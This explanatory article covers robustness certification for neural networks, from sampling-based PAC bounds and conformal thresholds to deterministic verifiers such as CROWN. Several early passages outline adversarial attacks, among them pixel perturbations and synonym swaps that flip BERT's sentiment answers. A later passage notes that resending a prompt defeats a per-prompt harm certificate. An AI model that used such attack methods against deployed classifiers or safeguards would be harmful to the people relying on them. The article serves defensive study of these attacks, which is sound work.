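# Probabilistic (PAC-style) robustness certification for neural networks

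## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a neural network's answer stays the same when someone alters its input within stated limits. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, an image classifier names the object in a photograph, and a sentiment classifier marks a film review as positive or negative. A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the highest-scoring one. In the early 2010s, researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen alterations can change these answers. Researchers then proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke most of them. Certificates can avoid this cycle because they can cover every alteration of a given kind, including those that no attacker has tried.

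Exact proofs are too slow for large networks, so many methods accept a small, stated chance of error. Two such certificates can be worded almost identically but give very different protection, depending on what the probability is taken over.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. People see no difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet went from answering "panda" with 57.7% confidence to answering "gibbon" with 99.3% (the figures appear in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images).

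An attack does damage because it chooses the direction of each shift. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of typical size m. An attacker who adds r to every value with a positive weight and subtracts r from every value with a negative one raises the score by r·m·n. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and move the score by only about r·m·√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528, so the attack moves the score almost 400 times as far as a typical random change. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are similar enough for the same attack to work. In one of their experiments, a handwritten-digit classifier got 89.4% of adversarial images wrong. Training on randomly perturbed images reduced this error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

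Attackers can't change text by tiny amounts as they can pixels, so they swap words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives an example of an attack on an ordinarily trained sentiment classifier that swaps only one word. A reviewer praises a film by Rohmer despite its portrayal of the French lower classes as "hideous" louts, and the attack changes "hideous" to "ghastly". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that ranks the words of a text by their effect on the classifier's score, then replaces the influential ones with near-synonyms until the answer changes. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

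Those numbers probably overstate how well the attacks work. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had people judge the substitutions made by four attack methods of this type, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the resulting attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. If a substitution changes what a review means, a changed answer may well be correct. Anyone who writes a certificate therefore has to decide in advance which alterations it covers.

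### The perturbation set, for one input and for all

The perturbation set is the set of altered versions of an input that a certificate covers. For images it is usually a ball, meaning every image within some distance r of the original. Under the ℓ∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than r. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (from black to white), 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. For text, the set might contain every version with at most d words changed.

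A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input in the perturbation set around x, that is, if f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. A certificate for one photograph therefore doesn't show that the classifier is robust at another.

Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be locally robust at every possible input. Any other classifier has a boundary between two classes, and a tiny perturbation can change the class of an input right beside it. Definitions of global robustness therefore need an exception. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the classifier abstain, and requires that no two inputs within distance r of each other be assigned different classes. The abstentions form a strip between the classes. A classifier that always abstains meets this definition, so accuracy matters too. *Probably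 Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that requires local robustness only where the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

### Attacks, proofs and what a proof leaves open

For a given input, r* is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. If an attack succeeds at distance 2 and a certificate holds at radius 0.5, then r* is between 0.5 and 2. A failed attack proves no bound on r*. As Cohen and colleagues observe, it shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. Some methods estimate r* without proving a bound, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, distinguish these estimates from certified lower bounds even when the estimates are good.

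A verifier, the program that tries to produce the proof, is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Most practical verifiers are sound and incomplete. When such a verifier fails to certify an input, the user cannot tell whether the input is vulnerable or the method was too crude to prove it robust. Completeness is computationally demanding because deciding exactly whether the property holds is an NP-complete problem, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) points out.

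A certificate's soundness also depends on the certifier's code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers whose code did not match the theorem. One cause was power iteration, a standard numerical shortcut that approximates a quantity the proof needs to bound. The three researchers therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code.

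Even a sound certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "panda" to everything would get a certificate for every image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody knows the true class in deployment, that an image an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, and that users who hear the word "guarantee" may relax other precautions. They even use the term "security theater".

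The complaint is fair, but only up to a point. If a system certifies an image at radius r and the attacker moved it by at most r, then the original lies inside the certified ball, and the classifier would have given it the same answer. To get a certified wrong answer on an image that the classifier would otherwise have got right, the attacker must go beyond r or use an alteration outside the set, such as a rotation. The dispute is therefore about whether real attackers stay inside the set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends small-distance certificates as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, which seems the most one can claim for them. In the laboratory, researchers have the true labels, so they can report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius.

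### The PAC sentence

Probabilistic certificates share a form borrowed from learning theory, where it goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC:

> With confidence at least 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest failure rate that the certificate allows for the network. The error probability δ is the largest chance that the certification procedure issues a false certificate because its random sample was misleading.

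Shrinking ε takes many more samples than shrinking δ by the same factor. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, proved that (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + 1) random samples suffice for their certificate, provided that none of them produces a failure. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 25,000 samples. Making δ a hundred thousand times smaller nearly doubles the count, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. A very high confidence level is therefore easy to reach, so ε is usually the number to look at.

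### Four places where the probability can enter

The confidence 1 − δ always refers to the certifier's own sample. The failure rate can refer to several things, and some certificates have none. This determines what an attacker who chooses the input can still do.

Start with the case where it is absent, so that the certifier's sample is the only source of chance:

> With 99.9% confidence, the classifier answers "panda" for every image within ℓ2 distance 0.5 of this one.

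This is a worst-case certificate, because it covers every member of the perturbation set. Cohen and colleagues issue such certificates by randomized smoothing, which replaces the original network (the base model) with a majority vote of its answers on randomly altered copies of the input (the smoothed model). The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. They used 100,000 random copies per certificate and set δ, the maximum probability that a certificate is false, to 0.001. If the certificate is true, an attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change the majority answer. The attacker may still be able to make the system abstain often by pushing an input towards a near-tie, because the system has to estimate the vote from a sample each time it answers. The noise must also be fresh for every query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026)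 makes this assumption explicit by defining an attacker who has full knowledge of the network but does not know the upcoming noise.

Move the probability onto the perturbations and the sentence barely changes:

> With 99.999% confidence, at most 0.1% of the images drawn at random from the ball around this one receive a different answer.

Anderson and Sojoudi certify this by drawing random altered images and checking that the correct class outscores its rival on all of them. The result is an average-case certificate, which covers all but a fraction ε of the cases drawn from a stated distribution. This may be the right guarantee for a camera with a noisy sensor. It is close to worthless against an attacker, who will look for the remaining 0.1% of cases, and the weighted-sum arithmetic above shows how rarely random draws come near the most harmful change. The weaker guarantee allows a larger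 certified radius. *PROVEN* (2018), an earlier method, reported that it could certify larger radii than worst-case analysis by leaving 0.01% of the probability uncovered.

A certificate can also average over inputs:

> With 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of photographs from this source have an answer-changing image within distance r.

Here the attacker may search the whole ball around each photograph and will still fail on more than 99% of them. This guarantee holds only for photographs drawn at random from the same source as the sample. An attacker who chooses the photograph can choose a vulnerable one or use an image unlike anything in the sample. Blohm and colleagues obtain certificates of this type, restricted to confident answers, by running a robustness oracle on a random sample of inputs. The oracle can be any procedure that reports how far one input can move before the answer changes,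 such as a verifier or an attack. If it is an attack, the guarantee covers only failures that this attack can find.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also average over inputs, which lets them certify an ImageNet photograph with one run of the network, where smoothing used 1,950. Their bound limits how often, on average, the system approves an input whose answer an attacker has flipped. The average also covers calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can exceed the limit. The limit also isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular class or group of inputs.

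Finally, the model itself may be random. A language model normally draws each word of its reply from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer now and a harmful one a minute later. A certificate can bound how often:

> With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the model's replies to this prompt are harmful.

A classifier, a word list or a person has to decide what counts as "harmful". The certificate covers only one prompt, so an attacker can easily get outside it by changing a single word. The attacker can also just resend the same prompt. If the true rate of harmful replies is 1%, a hundred attempts yield at least one with probability 63%.

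### One letter, several meanings

From here on, r is the radius of the perturbation set, ε is the tolerated failure rate, and δ is the error probability of the certifying procedure. Many papers instead write ε for the radius, and several use δ for the perturbation itself.

| Work | Radius | Failure rate | Error probability | Also note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | R | none | α | ε is the random noise, δ the attacker's change |
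| Li and colleagues | ε | none | α | |
| Leino and colleagues | ε | none | none | |
| *PROVEN* | ε | 1 − γ | none | γ goes by the name "confidence" |
| Anderson and Sojoudi | α | ε | δ | δ is also the random noise |
| Blohm and colleagues | ρ | ε | δ | |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | r | α | δ, in one variant | δ is also the attacker's change |

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), ε is also used for the margin of error of an estimated failure rate, and Jin and colleagues use it for the minimum similarity an altered text must have to the original. So "ε = 0.01" can mean that each pixel changed by a hundredth of its range or that one case in a hundred fails, and the reader can tell which only from the paper's definitions.

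## How a finite sample becomes a bound

All probabilistic certificates are based on running a network a limited number of times, counting the failures, and inferring how it would behave on other runs. Most of the statistics for this are older than neural networks and do not depend on what the network does, so the same formulas work for altered photographs and for replies from a language model.

### No failures in n trials

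Suppose that each trial fails with some unknown probability p, independently of the others. A trial could be one randomly altered copy of a photograph, with a changed answer counting as a failure. If p is greater than ε, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is smaller than (1 − ε)^n. The tester therefore picks n large enough that

> (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

and issues a certificate only if all n trials succeed. A network that fails more often than ε then has at most a chance δ of getting one. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which for small ε is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = δ = 0.001 the answer is 6,905 trials.

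This formula does not depend on the size of the network. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply bounds of this kind to simulated robots and stress that only the number of runs and the chosen error rate matter, however complex the system. A larger network makes each trial slower but does not require more trials, so sampling can be used on networks far too large for exact proof.

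The error probability δ is the chance that a network passes the test even though its true failure rate is above ε. It is not the probability that a network that passed is bad. If δ = 0.001 and a tester tries 10,000 networks whose failure rates are all slightly above ε, about ten will pass and receive false certificates. Anyone who publishes many certificates therefore has to account for their combined chance of error.

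The test can also reject good networks. A network that fails once in 10,000 trials has a failure rate ten times lower than ε = 0.001 requires, yet it gets through 6,905 trials without a failure only half the time. The argument also covers only one kind of failure, which the tester must define before drawing the sample. Covering a whole family of possible failure regions with one sample requires another tool, the ε-net.

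### Why an estimate needs millions of trials

Often people want to know the failure rate itself, and not only that it lies below a limit. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Whatever p is, the chance that the observed rate differs from p by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

> n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With t = δ = 0.001, that is about 3.8 million trials, or 550 times as many as before. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* defines its PAC guarantee in this two-sided way, so it starts from a sample count that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

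Most of the gap arises because estimating p to within ±0.001 for any network is a harder problem. The estimate has to work even when p is near one half, where the observed rate varies most, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Keeping the error within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence requires a standard deviation of about 0.0003, which takes about 2.7 million trials even with an ideal method. When p is near zero, the observed rate varies little. At p = 0.001, its standard deviation is only 0.0004 after 6,905 trials.

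Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare failures because it allows for the same large fluctuations whatever the failure probability p. After 6,905 trials without a failure, its one-sided version shows only that p is at most 2.2%, while the zero-failure argument gives a bound of 0.1% from the same data.

### A few failures: the Clopper-Pearson interval

The zero-failure test has no use for a sample that contains a failure. Clopper and Pearson removed this limitation in 1934. Suppose that k of the n trials failed. For each candidate value of p, work out how likely k or fewer failures would be, and discard the value if that probability is below δ. The largest surviving value is the upper bound U, and it solves

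> Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For k = 0 the sum has one term, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 in this equation and solves a mirror-image equation for the lower end. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided form for the rate of harmful replies to a prompt.

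The proof that U is valid matters for the dispute described below. U increases with k, so if the true rate is p, the bound is wrong only when k is at or below a fixed number k*. By construction, the chance of k* or fewer failures at rate p is less than δ. U is therefore valid even though the tester learns k, and hence U, only after the experiment.

For example, 3 failures in 10,000 trials with δ = 0.001 give an observed rate of 0.03% and U ≈ 0.131%. If the true failure rate were 0.131%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures would be about 0.000002, 0.00003, 0.00018 and 0.00079, which add up to 0.001. Because U is above 0.1%, this sample cannot certify ε = 0.001. With 13,058 trials, the tester can allow three failures and still certify 0.1% at the same δ. That is less than twice the 6,905 trials of the zero-failure test, and a network with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 96%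 of the time instead of half the time. A tester who expects rare failures should therefore choose a sample size that allows a few.

Because failures come in whole numbers, the true error probability is often below δ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this makes the interval conservative and proposes a randomized version that removes the conservatism. Vincent and colleagues note that no method without randomization can improve on the one-sided interval. Several popular alternatives are narrower only because they don't guarantee their stated confidence. For instance, the textbook formula "observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" gives an interval of width zero when there are no failures, however small the sample.

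### Choosing the sample size after seeing the results

The calculations so far assume that the tester fixed n before the first trial. Suppose that the tester plans 6,905 trials, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 9,230, because the formula allows one failure at that size. Each test alone has an error probability of 0.001, but a network with a failure rate of just over 0.1% now has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is about 0.0017. This chance keeps rising with more checks. If the tester can continue indefinitely, the interval is certain to exclude the true rate eventually.

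Nazeri and colleagues plot an interval that shrinks steadily as their sample of replies grows, then jumps each time a harmful reply turns up. Someone who can choose when to stop sampling may be tempted to stop before the next jump.

The simplest fix is to schedule the looks in advance and divide δ among them. With two looks at 0.0005 each, the first needs 7,598 clean trials instead of 6,905. A more flexible fix is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at the same time with probability 1 − δ. The tester can therefore stop at any point and the guarantee still holds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* applies confidence sequences to randomized smoothing, where testers usually draw a predetermined number of noisy copies. A tester checking whether an input is robust at a given radius can instead stop drawing copies once the answer is clear.

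A test of this kind works like a bet against the claim that the network fails at a rate of ε or more. With ε = δ = 0.001 again, the tester starts with a capital of 1. Each success multiplies the capital by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.0001 divided by its probability at a rate of 0.001. If the true rate is 0.001, the expected capital stays at 1, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 shows that, in either case, the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore check the capital after every trial and certify the network as soon as the capital reaches 1,000.

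A test that lets us check the results at any time needs 7,672 trials if none of them fails, 11% more than the fixed test. Each failure adds about 2,560 trials, but a single failure no longer ends the attempt. A network with a true failure rate of 0.0001 will eventually pass, after about 10,300 trials on average.

### Conformal thresholds and the double-step guarantee

To count failures, the tester must define a failure in advance. Conformal prediction instead uses the sample to set the limit, for example on how far a network's outputs move when its input changes at random. The tester runs m calibration trials, gives each a score (larger means more unusual), sorts the scores, and uses the ℓ-th smallest as a threshold. The coverage is the probability that a new trial's score is at most the threshold.

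The best-known guarantee is that if ℓ is (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, then coverage is at least 1 − ε on average over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. A particular sample can still give too low a threshold. With 100,000 scores and ε = 0.0001, ℓ is 99,991, and the coverage of the resulting threshold exceeds 0.9999 with only 54% confidence.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a guarantee for the particular calibration sample that the tester has. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of that sample, coverage is at least 1 − ε. Statisticians call this "training-conditional" coverage, and some verification tools call it the "double-step" guarantee, since it has one probability inside another. It is a PAC guarantee in which failure means that the score exceeds the threshold. To raise the confidence, the tester sets the threshold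 at a higher-ranked calibration score.

NNV3's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation of a neural-network verifier, works through a case with 100,000 scores and the second-largest as the threshold. It gives a coverage above 0.9999 with a confidence above 0.9995. The binomial formula confirms this. Let t be the score that a new trial exceeds with probability exactly 0.0001. Coverage is too low only if the threshold lies below t, and since the threshold is the second-largest score, this requires that at most one of the 100,000 scores exceed t. The probability of that is

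> 0.9999^100,000 + 100,000 · 0.0001 · 0.9999^99,999 ≈ 0.0000454 + 0.0004538 = 0.0004992

The confidence is therefore 0.9995008, so the claim is correct by a very small margin. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, takes the third-largest of 200,000 scores as the threshold and states a confidence above 0.999999 for the same coverage. This claim is also correct, since the chance of two or fewer scores above t is about 0.00000046.

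Papers usually write these probabilities with the beta distribution, which gives the same numbers. Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but the loss is as large here as before. For NNV3's 100,000 scores, it guarantees only about 99.4% coverage. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new arguments that, with high probability, the method comes close to its intended coverage for the calibration data in hand.

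### Does the conformal guarantee certify safety?

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several papers that used the double-step guarantee to certify control systems and robots are incorrect, and that the field should use binomial intervals such as the Clopper-Pearson interval. One of their two objections is stronger than the other.

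Vovk's theorem requires the tester to choose the rank and the tolerance before seeing the calibration data. Lin and Bansal (2023) reversed this order in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They sampled 3,684,118 starting states that a neural network had marked as safe for three vehicles, found that 731 were unsafe, and then applied the conformal theorem using this count. They also assign a probability distribution to the share of safe states, although that share is a fixed number once the set and the sampling distribution are fixed. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, agree that an observed count cannot define the conformal error rate.

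Lin and Bansal's derivation fails, but their bound is still valid because the equation they solve for their tolerance is the Clopper-Pearson equation. From 731 failures, they conclude with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the marked states are safe. The binomial proof supports exactly this figure, and it does not require the number of failures to be known in advance. Coppola and Mazo also criticise Vincent and colleagues, whose failure-rate bound is valid for the same reason. It is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, whether or not Vincent and colleagues are right to link it to conformal prediction.

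Dietrich and colleagues fix the conformal argument by making it hold for every possible failure count at once, which requires dividing δ by the number of trials plus one. This correction is valid but makes the bound looser than necessary. For one failure in 100,000 trials and δ = 0.0005, it raises the tolerance from about 0.00010 to 0.00022. The binomial proof avoids this increase because it only has to rule out one bad event.

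Coppola and Mazo's other objection is that the conformal guarantee cannot bound a failure rate even when the tester fixes everything in advance. They illustrate this with two calibration trials, each either safe or unsafe. For a suitable rank, the method predicts "safe" unless both trials were unsafe, in which case it returns the useless prediction "safe or unsafe". The theorem gives this procedure a confidence of ε². Suppose the true unsafe rate is above ε and one of the two trials was unsafe. The method predicts "safe", and the tester would like to conclude that the unsafe rate is at most ε. That conclusion is false, and Coppola and Mazo take this as proof that the method gives no confidence interval.

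Any confidence interval is sometimes false, but its confidence level limits how often. If the unsafe rate b is above ε, the procedure gives a false answer unless both trials are unsafe, so it avoids error with probability b². This is more than ε², the confidence stated in the theorem. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for one failure in two trials, at confidence ε², is also exactly ε. The example looks absurd because two trials establish almost nothing. For ε = 0.1, the confidence is 1%.

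The objection does not apply to how verifiers such as NNV3 use the guarantee. They fix the number of trials and the rank beforehand, then use the calibration scores to set the size of a conformal reachable set, a region meant to contain most of the network's outputs. The verifier checks whether the predicted class has the highest output everywhere in that region. If the scores vary widely, the region is large, the classes overlap, and the verifier returns "unknown", the equivalent of the useless prediction. A certificate can be false only if the region covers less than 1 − ε of the outputs, which happens with probability at most δ.

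The wording of the results is a bigger problem. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) call a pixel of a labelled image robust if its label stays the same under all allowed perturbations, but their region covers only a fraction 1 − ε of the perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. The certificate is therefore average-case, and "robust" should be qualified accordingly.

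Coppola and Mazo's advice to count failures and use the binomial interval is still good for yes-or-no questions, such as how often a fixed network fails. The interval is exact and easy to explain. A conformal threshold is worth the extra work when nobody knows beforehand where to set the limit. Vovk had already described the relation between the two bounds in 2012. They have nearly the same form, but the conformal bound uses the number of errors the tester planned for, while the binomial bound uses the number that occurred.

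### Independent draws and correct labels

Every bound above assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This is easy to arrange when the tester generates perturbations of a single photograph, but much harder when someone has to collect the photographs or prompts. For example, 6,905 frames from one video contain far less information than 6,905 separate photographs, although the formula gives both the same certificate. Data used to train or tune the network cannot serve as the sample either, because the network may do unusually well on it.

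The distribution can also change after certification. Vincent and colleagues concede that their assumption of an accurate simulator never holds exactly, and they calculate how much confidence the tester loses for a given mismatch. If the tester knows how the distribution has changed, they can correct for it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares several such corrections. One of them, by Park and colleagues, keeps each calibration point with a probability proportional to its weight under the new distribution, then applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the points that remain. This shrinks the sample, to about a tenth of its size if some inputs become ten times as common.

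Finally, the tester needs a way to recognise failures. For a classifier's robustness, the tester only has to compare the answer on the altered input with the answer on the original. Recognising harmful text requires an outside judgement. Nazeri and colleagues assume an oracle that labels each reply, and their bounds concern the replies that this oracle would label harmful. If the oracle misses one harmful reply in five, a certified rate of 0.1% means a true rate of up to 0.125%. More trials do not correct this error, because the oracle repeats the same mistakes on each new batch.

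## Proving robustness without sampling

Deterministic verifiers use the network's weights, rather than samples, to prove that a property holds for every input in the perturbation set. A successful proof leaves no failure rate ε or error probability δ, apart from possible rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. But the amount of computation grows with the size of the network, exponentially in the worst case, while the number of trials in a sampling test does not.

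### The verification problem

Much of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and each neuron then applies ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the network assigns class c to a photograph x₀, and write f_i for the score of class i. The verifier has to prove that

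> f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r and every other class i

or find a counterexample, an x in the ball for which this is false. The difference on the left is the margin.

Without the ReLUs, the margin would be a weighted sum of pixel values, and a simple formula would give its minimum over the ball. With ReLUs, the verifier can fix each neuron as either on (positive input) or off (negative input). The network is linear for each combination of these states, so a standard linear program can solve each case. But N neurons have up to 2^N combinations, which is about 10^90 for N = 300.

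Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the proof, which translates 3-SAT into a verification problem. In 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for many variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. The translation works because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The theorem is about the worst case, though. For a particular network and a small radius, most neurons may never switch between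 active and inactive, and proving robustness can be easy.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the approach that needs the least computation, finds a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. The lower limit of a weighted sum combines the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of the inputs with negative weights, and the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. If the margin's lower limit is positive after the last layer, the network is robust on the whole ball.

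Intervals are loose because they drop the connections between neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two layers of sums:

> y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ range over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives the bound [−4, 4] for z. But y₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and y₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2. Since z = 2x₁, it stays within [−2, 2].

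### Linear bounds and the ReLU relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this error by bounding the output with linear functions of the original inputs. It works backwards from the output, so in the example it starts from z = y₁ + y₂ and substitutes the formulas for y₁ and y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, which leaves 2x₁ and the exact range [−2, 2].

A ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero causes no difficulty, since it either passes its input on or outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

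> αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1.

If the output in the example is changed to ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), the linear bound is still better than the interval bound but no longer exact. The true maximum is 2. Intervals give 4, because each ReLU can reach 2. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each ReLU is y/2 + 1, so the output is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

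The lower bound depends on the slope α. The true minimum of ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) is 0. Taking α = 0 for both neurons gives exactly 0, while α = 1 gives 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. For the output ReLU(y₁) − y₁, whose minimum is also 0, α = 1 is exact and α = 0 gives −2. No fixed rule for choosing α is best for both outputs, so α-CROWN adjusts each neuron's slope by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the optimisation stops early, though it may be weaker.

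### Branch and bound

All of these methods are incomplete. Branch and bound makes the search complete by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each case separately.

Suppose a verifier must prove that ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) stays below 2.5. The linear bound of 3 is too loose, so the verifier splits on the sign of y₁. If y₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so the property holds. If y₁ is positive, the bound is y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier also splits on the sign of y₂. The output is 2x₁ when both are positive and y₁ when only y₁ is positive. Neither exceeds 2, so the property holds in all three cases.

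α,β-CROWN, which placed first of 13 tools in the annual verification competition according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, combines these ideas. The β stands for extra multipliers that bring a constraint such as "y₁ is positive" into the bound without solving a linear program for each case. This lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound many cases at the same time. Instead of splitting on neurons, the verifier can also cut up the input region, and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts the number of subregions that one GPU can process together in the tens of thousands.

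The order of the splits matters a lot, and much current work is about choosing it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a better rule for picking the next neuron to split. The rule made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on problems that need splitting and raised the number solved within the time limit from 411 to 413. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a graph of implications between neuron states, so that one decision can settle others. On image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, this proved more properties in less time, and the added work took at most 6% of the running time.

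These gains are useful, but in the worst case each additional undecided neuron still doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that runs twice as fast can handle just one more undecided neuron.

### Depth and memory

Depth makes the bounds looser. In the example above, the layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) doubles the width of the intervals every time it is applied. But two applications in a row only multiply the inputs by 2, so after 20 layers the true range is ±1,024 and the interval bound is ±1,048,576.

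CROWN would be exact on this example, which has no ReLUs. In a real network, CROWN's errors come from the undecided neurons. The upper line lies furthest above the ReLU at x = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 100 for [−200, 200]. Loose bounds in early layers therefore produce looser lines in later layers and leave more neurons undecided, which adds cases to split.

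Memory is the other limit, because a verifier has to hold the network's weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds, and the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two methods from large-model training for splitting this memory load between two GPUs.

Their first method, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the bound coefficients among GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, the bounds become looser. To choose the lines for a ReLU, CROWN needs bounds on that neuron's input, and computing them properly would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so the researchers used interval bounds instead. For digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds matched the single-GPU ones almost exactly at two layers, but were off by up to 5.6 at four layers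 and up to 792 at six. The bounds were still sound, but a margin bound that is too low by hundreds will hardly ever prove robustness.

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer's weights only while the verifier needs them. This does not change the arithmetic, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%.

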